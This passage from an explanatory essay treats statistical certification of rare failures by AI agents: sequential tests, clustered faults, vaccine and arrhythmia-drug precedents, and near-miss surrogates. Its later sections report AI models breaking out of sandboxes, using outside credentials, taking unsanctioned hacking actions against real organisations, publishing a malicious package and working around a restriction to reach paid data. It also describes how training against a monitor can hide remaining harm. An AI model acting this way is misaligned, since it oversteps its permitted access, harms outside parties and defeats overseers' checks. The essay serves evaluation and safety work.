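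Even an honest trial can have a poor human baseline. Schumi and Wittes insist on a "fair fight", which a trial fails to provide if, for example, it uses too low a dose of the standard drug. The ticket trial would be just as unfair if its engineers were new to the databases, worked under unusual time pressure or lacked the second check they normally get. MASAI had a better baseline because its control group received the usual double reading from mostly experienced radiologists.

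If the usual engineers are careless, a careless agent will pass even a fair comparison with them, so the agent should also have to pass the fixed-limit test. Requiring both tests can't raise the risk of false certification, though it gives a good agent two chances to fail.

### The same fault in every copy

People who do the same job make partly different mistakes, but copies of one agent run the same model with the same instructions, so they probably share the same faults. A trial that compares only average failure rates can miss this difference.

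Suppose the company handles a million tickets a year. Its engineers destroy about 100 databases a year, usually between 80 and 120. The agent never destroys data in ordinary work, but it misreads one kind of software update that arrives about once in ten years. When that happens, its copies destroy 1,000 databases before anyone stops them. The agent's long-run average is also 100 databases a year, but it has a 90% chance of finishing a one-year trial without destroying any, in which case the company would conclude that it was far safer than the engineers.

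Less extreme clustering also weakens the trial. Suppose each of the agent's faults destroys five databases before anyone notices. For the same expected number of losses, the variance of the agent's count is then five times what the formula assumes, and a trial with a margin of 2 needs about 2.6 million tickets instead of 880,000. If the company ignores the clustering and runs the smaller trial, an agent that is twice as dangerous as the engineers has about a 10% chance of passing instead of 2.5%.

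People's errors are not fully independent either, so the difference between people and copies of an agent is one of degree. Engineers who follow the same faulty written procedure will make the same mistake, and in the Swedish screening programme the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. Faults shared by copies of an agent are also easier to correct, because a developer who finds one can fix every copy at once, whereas retraining one engineer does not retrain the others.

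That advantage depends on finding the fault before it does much damage. The company could keep deleted tables for 30 days, limit how many databases the agent may change in an hour, and pause every copy after the first unexplained loss. It could also limit how many databases any single fault is allowed to destroy. A trial of ordinary length can't prove that the agent meets this limit, because the worst fault may not occur during the trial. The evidence has to come from testing the controls. If the agent's account can't permanently delete more than ten databases before a person reviews the work, testers can check that restriction by trying to break it.

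## Deciding as the data arrive: sequential stopping rules

The tests described so far fix the number of tickets in advance and judge the agent once, at the end. A company watching the results will often want to stop sooner. If the agent destroys five databases in its first thousand tickets, it has already failed the 45,800-ticket test. If it has destroyed none in 30,000, running the remaining tickets may look like a waste of money. A sequential design lets the company stop early under rules that still limit the chance of false certification.

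### How repeated looks inflate false certification

Suppose the company recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every ticket and certifies the agent as soon as the bound falls below 2 in 10,000. An agent that does not pass the failure-free plan at 15,000 tickets then gets another chance to pass at 23,700 tickets if it has had one loss, another at 31,500 if it has had two, and so on.

| The company keeps checking until | Chance that an unacceptable agent has passed |
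|---|---|
| 15,000 tickets | 5% |
| 23,700 tickets | 7.6% |
| 31,500 tickets | 9.4% |
| 38,800 tickets | 10.8% |
| 45,800 tickets | 11.9% |
| 97,200 tickets | about 17% |

The chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis keeps rising with each check, though more and more slowly. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary significance test continuously is certain to make this error eventually. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proves a related result for AI systems that generate an answer, check it, and release it once the check looks significant. If the system repeats an ordinary test at every step, the error rate of a single test no longer applies.

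### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic solution, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in 1945. The company first chooses two failure rates, an unacceptable one, p₀, and a safe one, p₁. After each ticket it calculates how much better the safe rate explains the results so far. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula for S failures in n tickets:

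L = S · ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) · ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

The agent passes when L reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and fails when L drops to ln[β/(1 − α)]. Testing continues while L is between these boundaries. α is the risk of certifying an unsafe agent, and β is the risk of failing a safe one.

In the ticket example, p₀ is 2 in 10,000, p₁ is 0.5 in 10,000, α is 5% and β is 10%, so the agent passes at a score of 2.89 and fails at −2.25. Each clean ticket adds 0.00015 to the score. Each loss (a destroyed database) subtracts ln 4, or about 1.39, because a loss is four times as likely at the unacceptable rate p₀ as at p₁. An agent with no losses therefore passes after 2.89/0.00015, or about 19,300 tickets, and each loss adds about 9,200 tickets to that.

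| Databases destroyed | The agent passes at ticket | The agent fails if the latest loss comes before ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,300 | – |
| 1 | 28,500 | one loss is never enough |
| 2 | 37,800 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 47,000 | 12,700 |
| 4 | 56,200 | 22,000 |

Wald also estimated the test's average length by dividing the expected final score by the average change in score per ticket. For a safe agent, the score rises by an average of 0.00015 − 0.00005 × 1.39, or about 0.00008, per ticket. It ends at 2.89 with probability 90% and at −2.25 with probability 10%, so its expected final value is 2.38. The test therefore takes about 29,000 tickets on average, compared with 45,800 in the fixed design.

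The estimate is slightly low because it treats failing agents as finishing exactly on the boundary, although the last loss usually carries them past it. The next table gives exact results. To keep the comparison fair, the fixed plan there also stops as soon as the agent destroys a fifth database.

| True rate per 10,000 | Fixed plan: average tickets | Fixed plan: chance of passing | Wald's test: average tickets | Wald's test: chance of passing |
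|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45,000 | 92% | 31,000 | 94% |
| 1 | 39,000 | 52% | 39,000 | 56% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 5.0% | 19,000 | 5.2% |

Wald's test saves about a third of the tickets for a safe agent and about a quarter for an unacceptable one. It saves almost nothing for an agent that only matches the engineers, because the accumulated evidence stays between the stopping boundaries for a long time. The test also has no maximum length, and about 19% of safe agents would need more than 45,800 tickets. A company with a fixed budget would have to cap the test and accept some loss of power.

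The order of the tickets matters more than in a fixed test. If the company starts with routine clean-ups and leaves changes to table layouts for later, an agent that is dangerous only on layout changes could pass before it is tested on one. The company should therefore shuffle the tickets.

The results also need to be checked as they come in. Stopping early saves the most time on this checking, since 14,000 fewer tickets at five minutes each is about 1,200 hours of work.

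### Why a few hundred clean runs are never enough

Stopping rules reduce the average number of tickets a test needs, but they can't lower the minimum needed to certify an agent. An agent that destroys data on 2 tickets in 10,000 has a 90% chance of completing 500 tickets without a loss, so any rule that certifies an agent after 500 clean tickets will certify at least 90% of such agents. To limit that share to 5%, the company has to wait for at least the 15,000 clean tickets that the failure-free plan requires.

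Wald's test requires 19,300 clean tickets, more than this minimum, because it also allows an agent to recover from a loss and pass. After 500 clean tickets, the score is only 0.075, and passing requires 2.89. An agent can fail much sooner, since two losses in the first 3,500 tickets are enough.

Large savings reported elsewhere usually concern common failures. Bhardwaj (2026) describes *AgentAssay*, a system for checking whether an agent has got worse after an update, and gives the example of an agent that should succeed 90% of the time but may have dropped to 80%. Bhardwaj reports that a fixed test needs 109 runs, while a sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is still fine or 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's formula gives about 54 runs in both cases, but even 54 is about half of 109. The test is short because both failure rates are high.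 It also starts from the assumption that the agent is fine, so the chance of passing a bad agent is β, which the example sets at 10%.

### Scheduled looks and error spending

Checking after every ticket is impractical if a committee has to confirm each loss. In a group-sequential design, the company looks at the results only a few times.

This suits the trial against the engineers, which required 88 data losses in about 880,000 tickets, with a 2.5% risk of false certification. If the company applied the 2.5% standard at each of five equally spaced looks, the overall risk would be about 7%. Two standard methods bring it back to 2.5%. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming method sets very strict thresholds at the early looks and leaves most of the 2.5% risk for the last one. The table shows the thresholds for the p-value, which is the probability of results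 at least as favourable as those observed if the agent is exactly at the margin.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.79% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.79% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 0.79% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.79% | 2.1% |

If the agent is as safe as the engineers, Pocock's method reduces the average trial to about 600,000 tickets but raises the maximum to about 1.06 million. O'Brien-Fleming averages about 660,000, with a maximum of about 900,000. O'Brien-Fleming is probably the better choice for a safety claim, because its average trial is only slightly longer and the company is less likely to stop before slow-developing faults have time to appear.

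Both methods originally assumed a fixed number of equally spaced looks, a restriction that error spending removes. The company decides in advance how much of its total risk it may use by each stage, and calculates the threshold for each look from what remains. In the test of the agent alone, for example, it could use one percentage point of its 5% risk at an early look. The agent would then need about 23,000 clean tickets to pass at that look, because an unacceptable agent has a 1% chance of getting that far without a loss.

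Risk spent at one look can't be recovered, so later corrections to the data behind that look cause trouble. The "anchoring assumption" in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* is that the data behind an earlier look will not change. Ticket data can easily break this assumption. An engineer might discover in week six that the agent destroyed a table in week one, after the company had counted that ticket as clean. If the definition of a loss allows 30 days for recovery, each look should include only tickets at least 30 days old.

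### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

Companies sometimes depart from their testing schedules because the budget runs out or a manager asks for another 10,000 tickets. Newer methods allow for such changes by treating a test as a bet.

A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the agent is safe. Each clean ticket multiplies the money by about 1.00015, and each destroyed database divides it by 4. The game is fair if the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000, because the frequent small gains balance the rare large losses. If the true rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average, so becoming rich is evidence that the rate is below 2 in 10,000.

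The gambler's money is an example of an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses e-processes to evaluate language models, defines one as a non-negative quantity E that starts at 1 and whose expected value is at most 1 at every possible stopping time τ, if the null hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a large value:

P(E_τ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5% risk, the company certifies the agent once the $1 has grown to $20. If the agent is unacceptable, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often the company checks and whatever its reason for stopping. The company can also pause the test and resume it later.

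The logarithm of the gambler's money is exactly Wald's score. This test differs from Wald's only in that the passing threshold rises from 18 to 20 and there is no boundary for failure. A clean agent needs about 20,000 tickets instead of 19,300. A safe agent needs about 37,000 on average instead of 31,000, because the company never stops the test to fail it.

The failure-free plan from earlier is equivalent to betting that the agent never fails. A gambler who makes that bet reaches $20 after only 15,000 clean tickets, but a single failure wipes out the whole stake. Betting on a failure rate of 0.5 in 10,000 takes longer to reach $20 but can survive an occasional failure.

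Anytime-valid tests even let a tester choose each new case after seeing the previous results, which helps when looking for weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues study an auditor who searches for any sizeable group of inputs on which an AI system performs below a target. They sometimes reach rigorous conclusions after only 20 observations, but these must concern common failures, because 20 observations without a failure bound the failure rate only at about 14%. Zhou and colleagues also show that passing an audit is evidence of general robustness only if the auditor is good enough to find a weakness when one exists.

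### Stopping for futility or harm

A company may want to end a test early because the agent is unlikely to pass, which statisticians call stopping for futility. Suppose an agent in the 45,800-ticket plan has destroyed four databases in its first 10,000 tickets. Even if its true failure rate is as low as the developers hope, it has only a 17% chance of finishing without a fifth loss. The company might reasonably stop the test and repair the agent.

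Stopping for futility reduces power, but it cannot raise the risk of false certification because it only removes chances to pass. The risk can rise if the company plans a futility rule, loosens the passing standard to compensate, and then ignores the rule because the developers ask for more time. In Wald's test, ignoring the boundary for failure can raise the risk of false certification to 5.6%. Using $20 as the threshold avoids this because its guarantee doesn't depend on any rule for giving up.

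Stopping a test for harm protects the people exposed to it, such as customers in a live trial. The company can use a loose statistical standard for this decision, because delaying a good agent by mistake is less harmful than letting more customers lose their data. One of the largest vaccine trials ever run combined a loose rule for detecting harm with a separate requirement for proving safety.

### Two rotavirus vaccines

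Regulators licensed RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. The virus caused more than 50,000 hospitalisations and 20 to 40 deaths a year in the United States, mostly in young children. Earlier trials of several candidate vaccines had found cases of intussusception, a dangerous obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. There were five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 on placebo, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

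The difference was not statistically significant, and investigators found no link to the vaccine. But six cases were too few to settle the question, since an exact 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.26 to more than 100.

CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* describes how, by July 1999, the national reporting system had received reports of intussusception in 15 vaccinated infants, and CDC recommended postponing the rotavirus vaccine. Investigators found that the risk rose by a factor of 20 to 30 in the two weeks after the first dose. Over the whole course, the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

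Merck was then developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it did not carry the same risk. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues describe the design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008). Merck randomly assigned infants to three doses of vaccine or placebo, and study staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. A blinded committee confirmed each case of intussusception. A separate safety board then learned which group the infant was in and compared the running case totals with a boundary.

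The board could recommend stopping whenever the 95% interval for the risk ratio lay entirely above 1. This would have happened if the first six cases within 42 days of a dose had all been in the vaccine group. A second boundary covered the first week after a dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. Merck chose not to correct for repeated looks, so a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of stopping the trial. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance of stopping it.

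To pass, the vaccine had to reach the end without crossing a boundary, and the upper bound on the risk ratio had to be 10 or less. Merck would check the upper bound after 60,000 infants and, if necessary, after every 10,000 more, up to 100,000. Only about eight cases were expected among the first 60,000 infants, and with that many cases the vaccine could pass only if it had no more cases than the placebo.

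The first 60,000 infants did not meet the requirement, so Merck enrolled more. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that, among 68,038 infants, there were six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose. After adjustment for the sequential design, the risk ratio was 1.6 (interval 0.4 to 6.4). A fixed design would have needed about 85,000 infants.

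The trial was good evidence that RotaTeq was not another RotaShield, but a margin of 10 is extremely wide. Merck chose it because so few cases would occur, so the margin reflected feasibility as much as any judgement about acceptable harm. RotaTeq did turn out to carry a small risk. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) used records of about 508,000 first doses and found roughly 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants. That would be about half a case among the 34,000 infants vaccinated in the trial. Even a very large and careful trial therefore missed a real harm, though it was about a tenth as common as RotaShield's and small compared with the vaccine's benefits.

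### Watching for harm after release

Health agencies check for such risks by repeatedly analysing medical records once a vaccine is in use. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the CDC and American health-care organisations, adopted Wald's test for weekly checks and tried it on the rotavirus vaccine.

Wald's test requires a specific alternative rate, which is awkward when nobody knows how dangerous a new vaccine might be. A test designed to detect a tenfold risk can take a long time to detect a doubling. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) instead uses the increased risk that best fits the data. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the procedure. At each look, analysts estimate the risk and calculate a score, which is the logarithm of the likelihood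 ratio between that estimate and no increase. They set the score to zero if the estimate shows no increase. They declare a signal if the score exceeds a critical value calculated before surveillance starts.

If c is the number of harmful events and μ is the number expected at the normal rate, the score for c > μ under the Poisson model is:

LLR = μ − c + c · ln(c/μ)

The ticket company could use this after release. Suppose it plans to watch the first 100,000 tickets and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the agent is as safe as the engineers. The critical value is then about 3.47. The company would get a signal from 5 losses in the first 10,000 tickets, 12 in the first 50,000 or 20 in all 100,000.

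MaxSPRT starts from the assumption that the product is safe, so finishing without a signal does not prove that the agent is safe. An agent with twice the engineers' loss rate would average 20 losses in 100,000 tickets and could easily finish with 18 and no signal.

Surveillance data also lack random assignment, and correcting for repeated looks doesn't remove bias. When the Datalink's staff tested their method on whooping-cough vaccines, the older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, although earlier studies had led them to expect the opposite. They traced this result to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which were most likely due to improved data collection. Agencies still rely on the method because it is fast. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, for example, compared illness after vaccination with background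 rates every month.

### Sequential tests of AI systems

The use closest to the ticket problem is testing whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test whether the model's success rate is below a safety threshold, with the burden of proof on the claim of absence. Their version of Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, similar to the saving of about a third in the ticket example. They also find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the claims based on them.

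Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. If a developer makes ten separate claims of absence and wants at most a 5% chance that any is wrong, the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, limits the risk for each claim to 0.5%. At a limit of 2 in 10,000, this increases the clean run needed for each claim from 15,000 to about 26,500. The correction is unnecessary if the developer releases the model only when all ten tests succeed, because a model that is unsafe in one respect would still have to pass the test for it.

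Robotics researchers have a more practical reason to stop early, because somebody has to reset the objects after every trial. They often run only 10 to 60 trials per setting. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compare two robot policies, the trained programs that control a robot's movements. After each pair of trials, their test either finds one policy better or continues, up to a maximum set in advance. If the evidence is still weak at that point, the test ends without a conclusion. It needed up to 40% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach from success or failure to scores for partial progress. These tests suit questions such as whether a robot folds shirts more reliably than before, but a few dozen trials could not show that it almost never injures anyone.

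Software companies increasingly require a new version to pass a statistical test before release, but these tests often use few runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends running each test case three to five times and, for safety rules, requires every run to succeed. With 100 cases and five runs each, an agent that fails on 2 in 10,000 runs would pass 90% of the time. The method builds cases from past failures, and a known fault may recur often enough for five runs to catch it. But five clean runs of one case only rule out failure rates above 45% on that case, at 95% confidence.

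Even ordinary changes in quality are hard to detect with so few runs. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and whose success rates were 80% to 90% before an update. With 20 to 200 test runs, the gate approved 22% to 35% of versions that had got worse, while a simple comparison of success rates approved 29% to 42%. When nothing had changed, the gate blocked 24% to 49% of versions or sent them to review.

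### How much clean operation to require after a repair

Developers usually respond to a serious failure by fixing its cause, and must then decide how much more testing the repaired system needs. Often they treat it as a new system and repeat the original failure-free test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software*, showed that this can be too lenient because it ignores the earlier failure, even though it also gives no credit for the successful runs before it.

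Suppose the company keeps the whole record and assumes the repair made the agent neither better nor worse. With one loss, the agent needs 23,700 tickets in total for the upper bound to fall below the limit. If the loss came at ticket 2,000, the agent needs 21,700 more clean tickets, well above the 15,000 in a repeat of the original test. If the loss came at ticket 14,000, it needs only 9,700 more.

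The second figure may be too lenient, because a repair can introduce a new fault that the first 14,000 tickets could not have revealed. A cautious company could require the larger of the remainder of the 23,700 tickets and a fresh run of 15,000. Littlewood and Wright based their own rules on Bayesian statistics, which combines the test results with the tester's prior belief about the failure rate. These rules limit how much doubt remains after the test, but they do not automatically limit the risk of false certification over repeated attempts. If the repair achieves nothing, the ticket company still has a 7.6% risk of certifying an unacceptable agent, because the agent gets two chances to pass. The company could bring that risk back to 5% by using Wald's scoring with the $20 threshold from the start, which requires about 29,200 tickets in total after one loss.

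## Surrogate endpoints: near misses, precursors and automated graders

All the designs so far need many tickets because the company counts only destroyed databases, which are rare. It could instead count a surrogate endpoint, which is a more frequent or earlier outcome that testers measure in place of the harm they care about. For the ticket agent, an obvious candidate is a near miss, meaning a command that would have permanently destroyed data if a permission error, a colleague's check or a backup had not prevented it.

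Suppose the engineers have 100 near misses for every loss, or 1 near miss per 100 tickets. The trial comparing the agent with the engineers needed 880,000 tickets to reach 88 losses, but it would reach 88 near misses in 8,800 tickets. The test of the agent alone, which allowed four losses in 45,800 tickets, would allow four near misses in about 460.

The saving depends on a conversion factor, c, the number of losses per near miss:

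loss rate = near-miss rate × c

For the engineers, c is 1/100. Suppose the agent has half as many near misses, but its c is 1/20 because it rarely stops to ask when something looks odd. It would then destroy data on 2.5 tickets in 10,000, which is 2.5 times the engineers' rate, even though it would look twice as safe on the near-miss test.

The company can measure the agent's c only by counting losses. If earlier versions of the agent had 10 losses and 1,000 near misses, the 95% interval for c runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Collecting that many losses and near misses would take 100,000 tickets at the engineers' rates. Counting near misses therefore reduces the number of tickets needed only if the company can reuse an old value of c for a new version.

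### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine's best-known warning about surrogates concerns irregular heartbeats. Heart-attack survivors who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Researchers designed the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing the beats would reduce deaths from arrhythmia (Pratt and Moye, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*).

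The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly. According to 2 Minute Medicine, they then randomised only patients whose arrhythmia had fallen by 80% to 90%, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone in the comparison. NEJM Clinician reports that 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
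|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Patients on the two drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die as those on placebo. After one year, 90% of patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% of the placebo group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Researchers stopped giving the two drugs and continued with a third, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both phases, reports that they ended that phase early too, because too many patients died of cardiac causes in their first two weeks on moricizine and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

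One likely reason for the failure is that extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them does not repair the damage. The drugs also slow electrical signals in the heart, an effect that a count of extra beats cannot capture. Slower signals can help a fatal rhythm start, especially when part of the heart is short of blood. This would fit the extra deaths from shock after a new heart attack, but the investigators concluded that the mechanism was unknown.

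A different surrogate might not have revealed the harm. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonfatal events were about equally common in the two groups, so counting them as near misses would not have shown that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

### How to validate a surrogate

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to stand in for the true outcome. The treatment has to affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the two have to be associated. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole effect. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, this last criterion is:

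P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For the tickets, this means that the chance of a loss is the same whether the agent or an engineer handled the ticket, both among tickets with a near miss and among those without one. An agent with a c of 1/20 violates this criterion. In CAST, extra beats were associated with death, but patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats and died more often.

The criterion is hard to verify because it requires that there be no difference, and a small study can easily miss one. Suppose the agent and the engineers each have 1,000 near misses, leading to 20 losses for the agent and 10 for the engineers. The agent's near misses appear twice as likely to become losses, but the difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10), even after about 200,000 tickets.

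Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a more practical test in 2000. In each of many randomised trials of similar treatments, analysts estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome, then check how well the first effect predicts the second across trials. An association between surrogate and outcome among individual patients is not enough, because patients with more extra beats may die more often even if a drug that removes the beats does not reduce deaths.

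Some surrogates do well on this test. In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues examined 18 trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. Treatments that reduced recurrence or death within three years also tended to reduce deaths within five, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the two effects. Recurrence is a plausible surrogate because it is usually how colon cancer kills after surgery. A near miss is a similarly plausible surrogate when a loss would require the same mistake and the failure of one known safeguard.

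### Near misses on the road

Road-safety researchers have counted near misses since the late 1960s, when General Motors observers at junctions recorded each time a driver braked or swerved to avoid a collision. Later researchers added measurements such as time to collision, the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction.

There is fairly good evidence that near misses predict ordinary crashes. In a 1985 study of junctions in the Kansas City area, Migletz, Glauz and Bauer found that some types of conflict predicted a junction's average number of crashes about as well as its past crashes did. The 100-Car Study, which filmed drivers in the Washington area for about a year, recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Feng Guo and colleagues later found that drivers with more near-crashes tended to have more crashes. They also found that using near-crashes gave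 more precise estimates of what makes driving risky, but tended to understate the risks.

The study provides weaker evidence about severe crashes, and little about deaths, because most of its 69 crashes were minor. A near miss also requires someone to avoid the collision at the last moment. A driver who falls asleep and leaves the road may never brake, so counts of sudden braking would miss some of the most dangerous driving.

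Waymo's record shows that the reduction in crashes at one level of severity can be a poor predictor of the reduction at the next. If its 82% reduction in injury crashes had also applied to serious crashes, the fleet would have had about 10 serious crashes through June 2026, but it had 3. The reduction in serious crashes would apparently have predicted fewer fatal crashes than the fleet had. These counts are small, and a few missing police reports could explain why there were fewer serious crashes than predicted.

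The crash risk that a conflict measure indicates also depends on who is driving. At a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, a person who takes a second to react has half a second left to brake, while a computer that reacts in a fifth of a second has 1.3 seconds. If researchers counted every such event as a near miss for both, the computer's near misses might be less likely to end in a crash. They could also be more likely to, for example if the computer reacts quickly but misjudges what a cyclist will do.

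### Policy violations by AI agents

For office agents, the closest equivalent to a traffic conflict is a broken rule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted each of 26 tasks five times. A language model checked every run for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and evasion of company policy.

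The language model rated each violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity in those runs)

Rabanser and colleagues kept this score out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare catastrophic harm. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and high-severity violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations.

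Princeton University publishes results for 13 agents, which make it possible to compare how often agents broke the rules with how badly:

| Safety rank | Runs with a violation | Average severity in those runs | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 13 | 33% | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The third-ranked agent had violations about a tenth as often as the last, but they were more severe, averaging 0.75. At least half of the runs with violations must therefore have had a high-severity one. The agent had only about four such runs, so this may be chance. Still, a company shouldn't assume that severe violations fall as fast as the total. The top agent's score of 1.00 is rounded up, since it had a violation in about one of its 130 runs.

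An agent with no high-severity violations in 130 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as 2.3%, more than 100 times the limit in the ticket example. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from pilot to production. This is sensible as one requirement among several, but the study did not track the agents after deployment, so it can't show that higher scores mean fewer disasters. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

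### Sandbox violations

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from real systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's November 2026 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

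That is a 92% reduction, far too large to dismiss as noise if the test had even a hundred scenarios. But serious incidents in real use may not fall by 92%, because they depend on how often the model has the opportunity to cause them as well as on how it behaves.

Mythos 5's earlier incidents show how much opportunity matters. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21% (95% interval about 10% to 36%).

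Incidents were far rarer in Anthropic's own audit. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the company began the audit after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the audit found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs, and that only one of those six runs involved Mythos 5. In that run, the model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it.

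The runs in the audit were supposed to be offline, but faulty network settings had left some connected to the internet. In a closed sandbox, the same attacks would have been near misses. The conversion factor c therefore depends heavily on the environment, and a change to network settings could raise it even if the model stayed the same.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases that had minimal impact, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and one that worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. These may be better precursors than sandbox violations because some arose in ordinary work, but a developer would also need to count how many tasks offered the same opportunity.

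Testers could check whether the sandbox result carries over by repeating the institute's exercise with Mythos 5.2 on a closed replica of the internet. If the model completed 43 runs without an unsanctioned action, the upper bound on its rate of such actions would be 6.7%, about a third of Mythos 5's observed rate. This would support a large improvement but wouldn't confirm the 92% figure, and it would apply only to hacking exercises, not everyday use.

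To validate the measure properly, developers would need to compare violation rates with later harm across many models. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical treatments, considers a surrogate's correlation high if the lower confidence limit is at least 0.85. To meet that threshold with 20 models, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.94. In the ticket example, measuring each model's loss rate over 100,000 tickets would take two million tickets, and a model that matched the engineers would still have only about ten losses. Such a study is feasible only with records from agents already in use, most of which would be agents that companies considered safe enough to release. Methods that extrapolate from how often a model can be made to produce a harmful output need the same validation.

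Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 provides some evidence that internal measures miss important behaviour. External evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents. Anthropic says its automated audit may have blind spots, including very long tasks, work with other agents and tasks that are impossible without leaving the sandbox. Results also depend on which environments are examined, since Anthropic's classifier flagged no credential misuse by Mythos 5.1 in one fixed set of training environments but flagged 0.43% of episodes across the model's full training mix.

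### Training against the surrogate

A surrogate can stop predicting losses once developers use it to train the agent. Suppose an agent has 200 near misses and 2 losses per 10,000 tickets. Half the losses come from delete commands, which a monitor flags as near misses when a safeguard stops them. The other half come from overwriting tables, which the monitor does not flag. The developers penalise the agent for every flagged near miss, and near misses fall by 90%, to 20.

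Losses from deletions fall to 0.1 per 10,000 tickets, but losses from overwriting stay at 1, for a total of 1.1. If the company assumed that losses had fallen in proportion, it would estimate 0.2, less than a fifth of the true rate. If the agent has also learned to overwrite tables where it used to delete them, the true rate is even higher.

Training can also make the agent safer in ways the monitor doesn't measure. If the agent learns to make a copy before changing anything, losses from overwriting will fall too. The near-miss count falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

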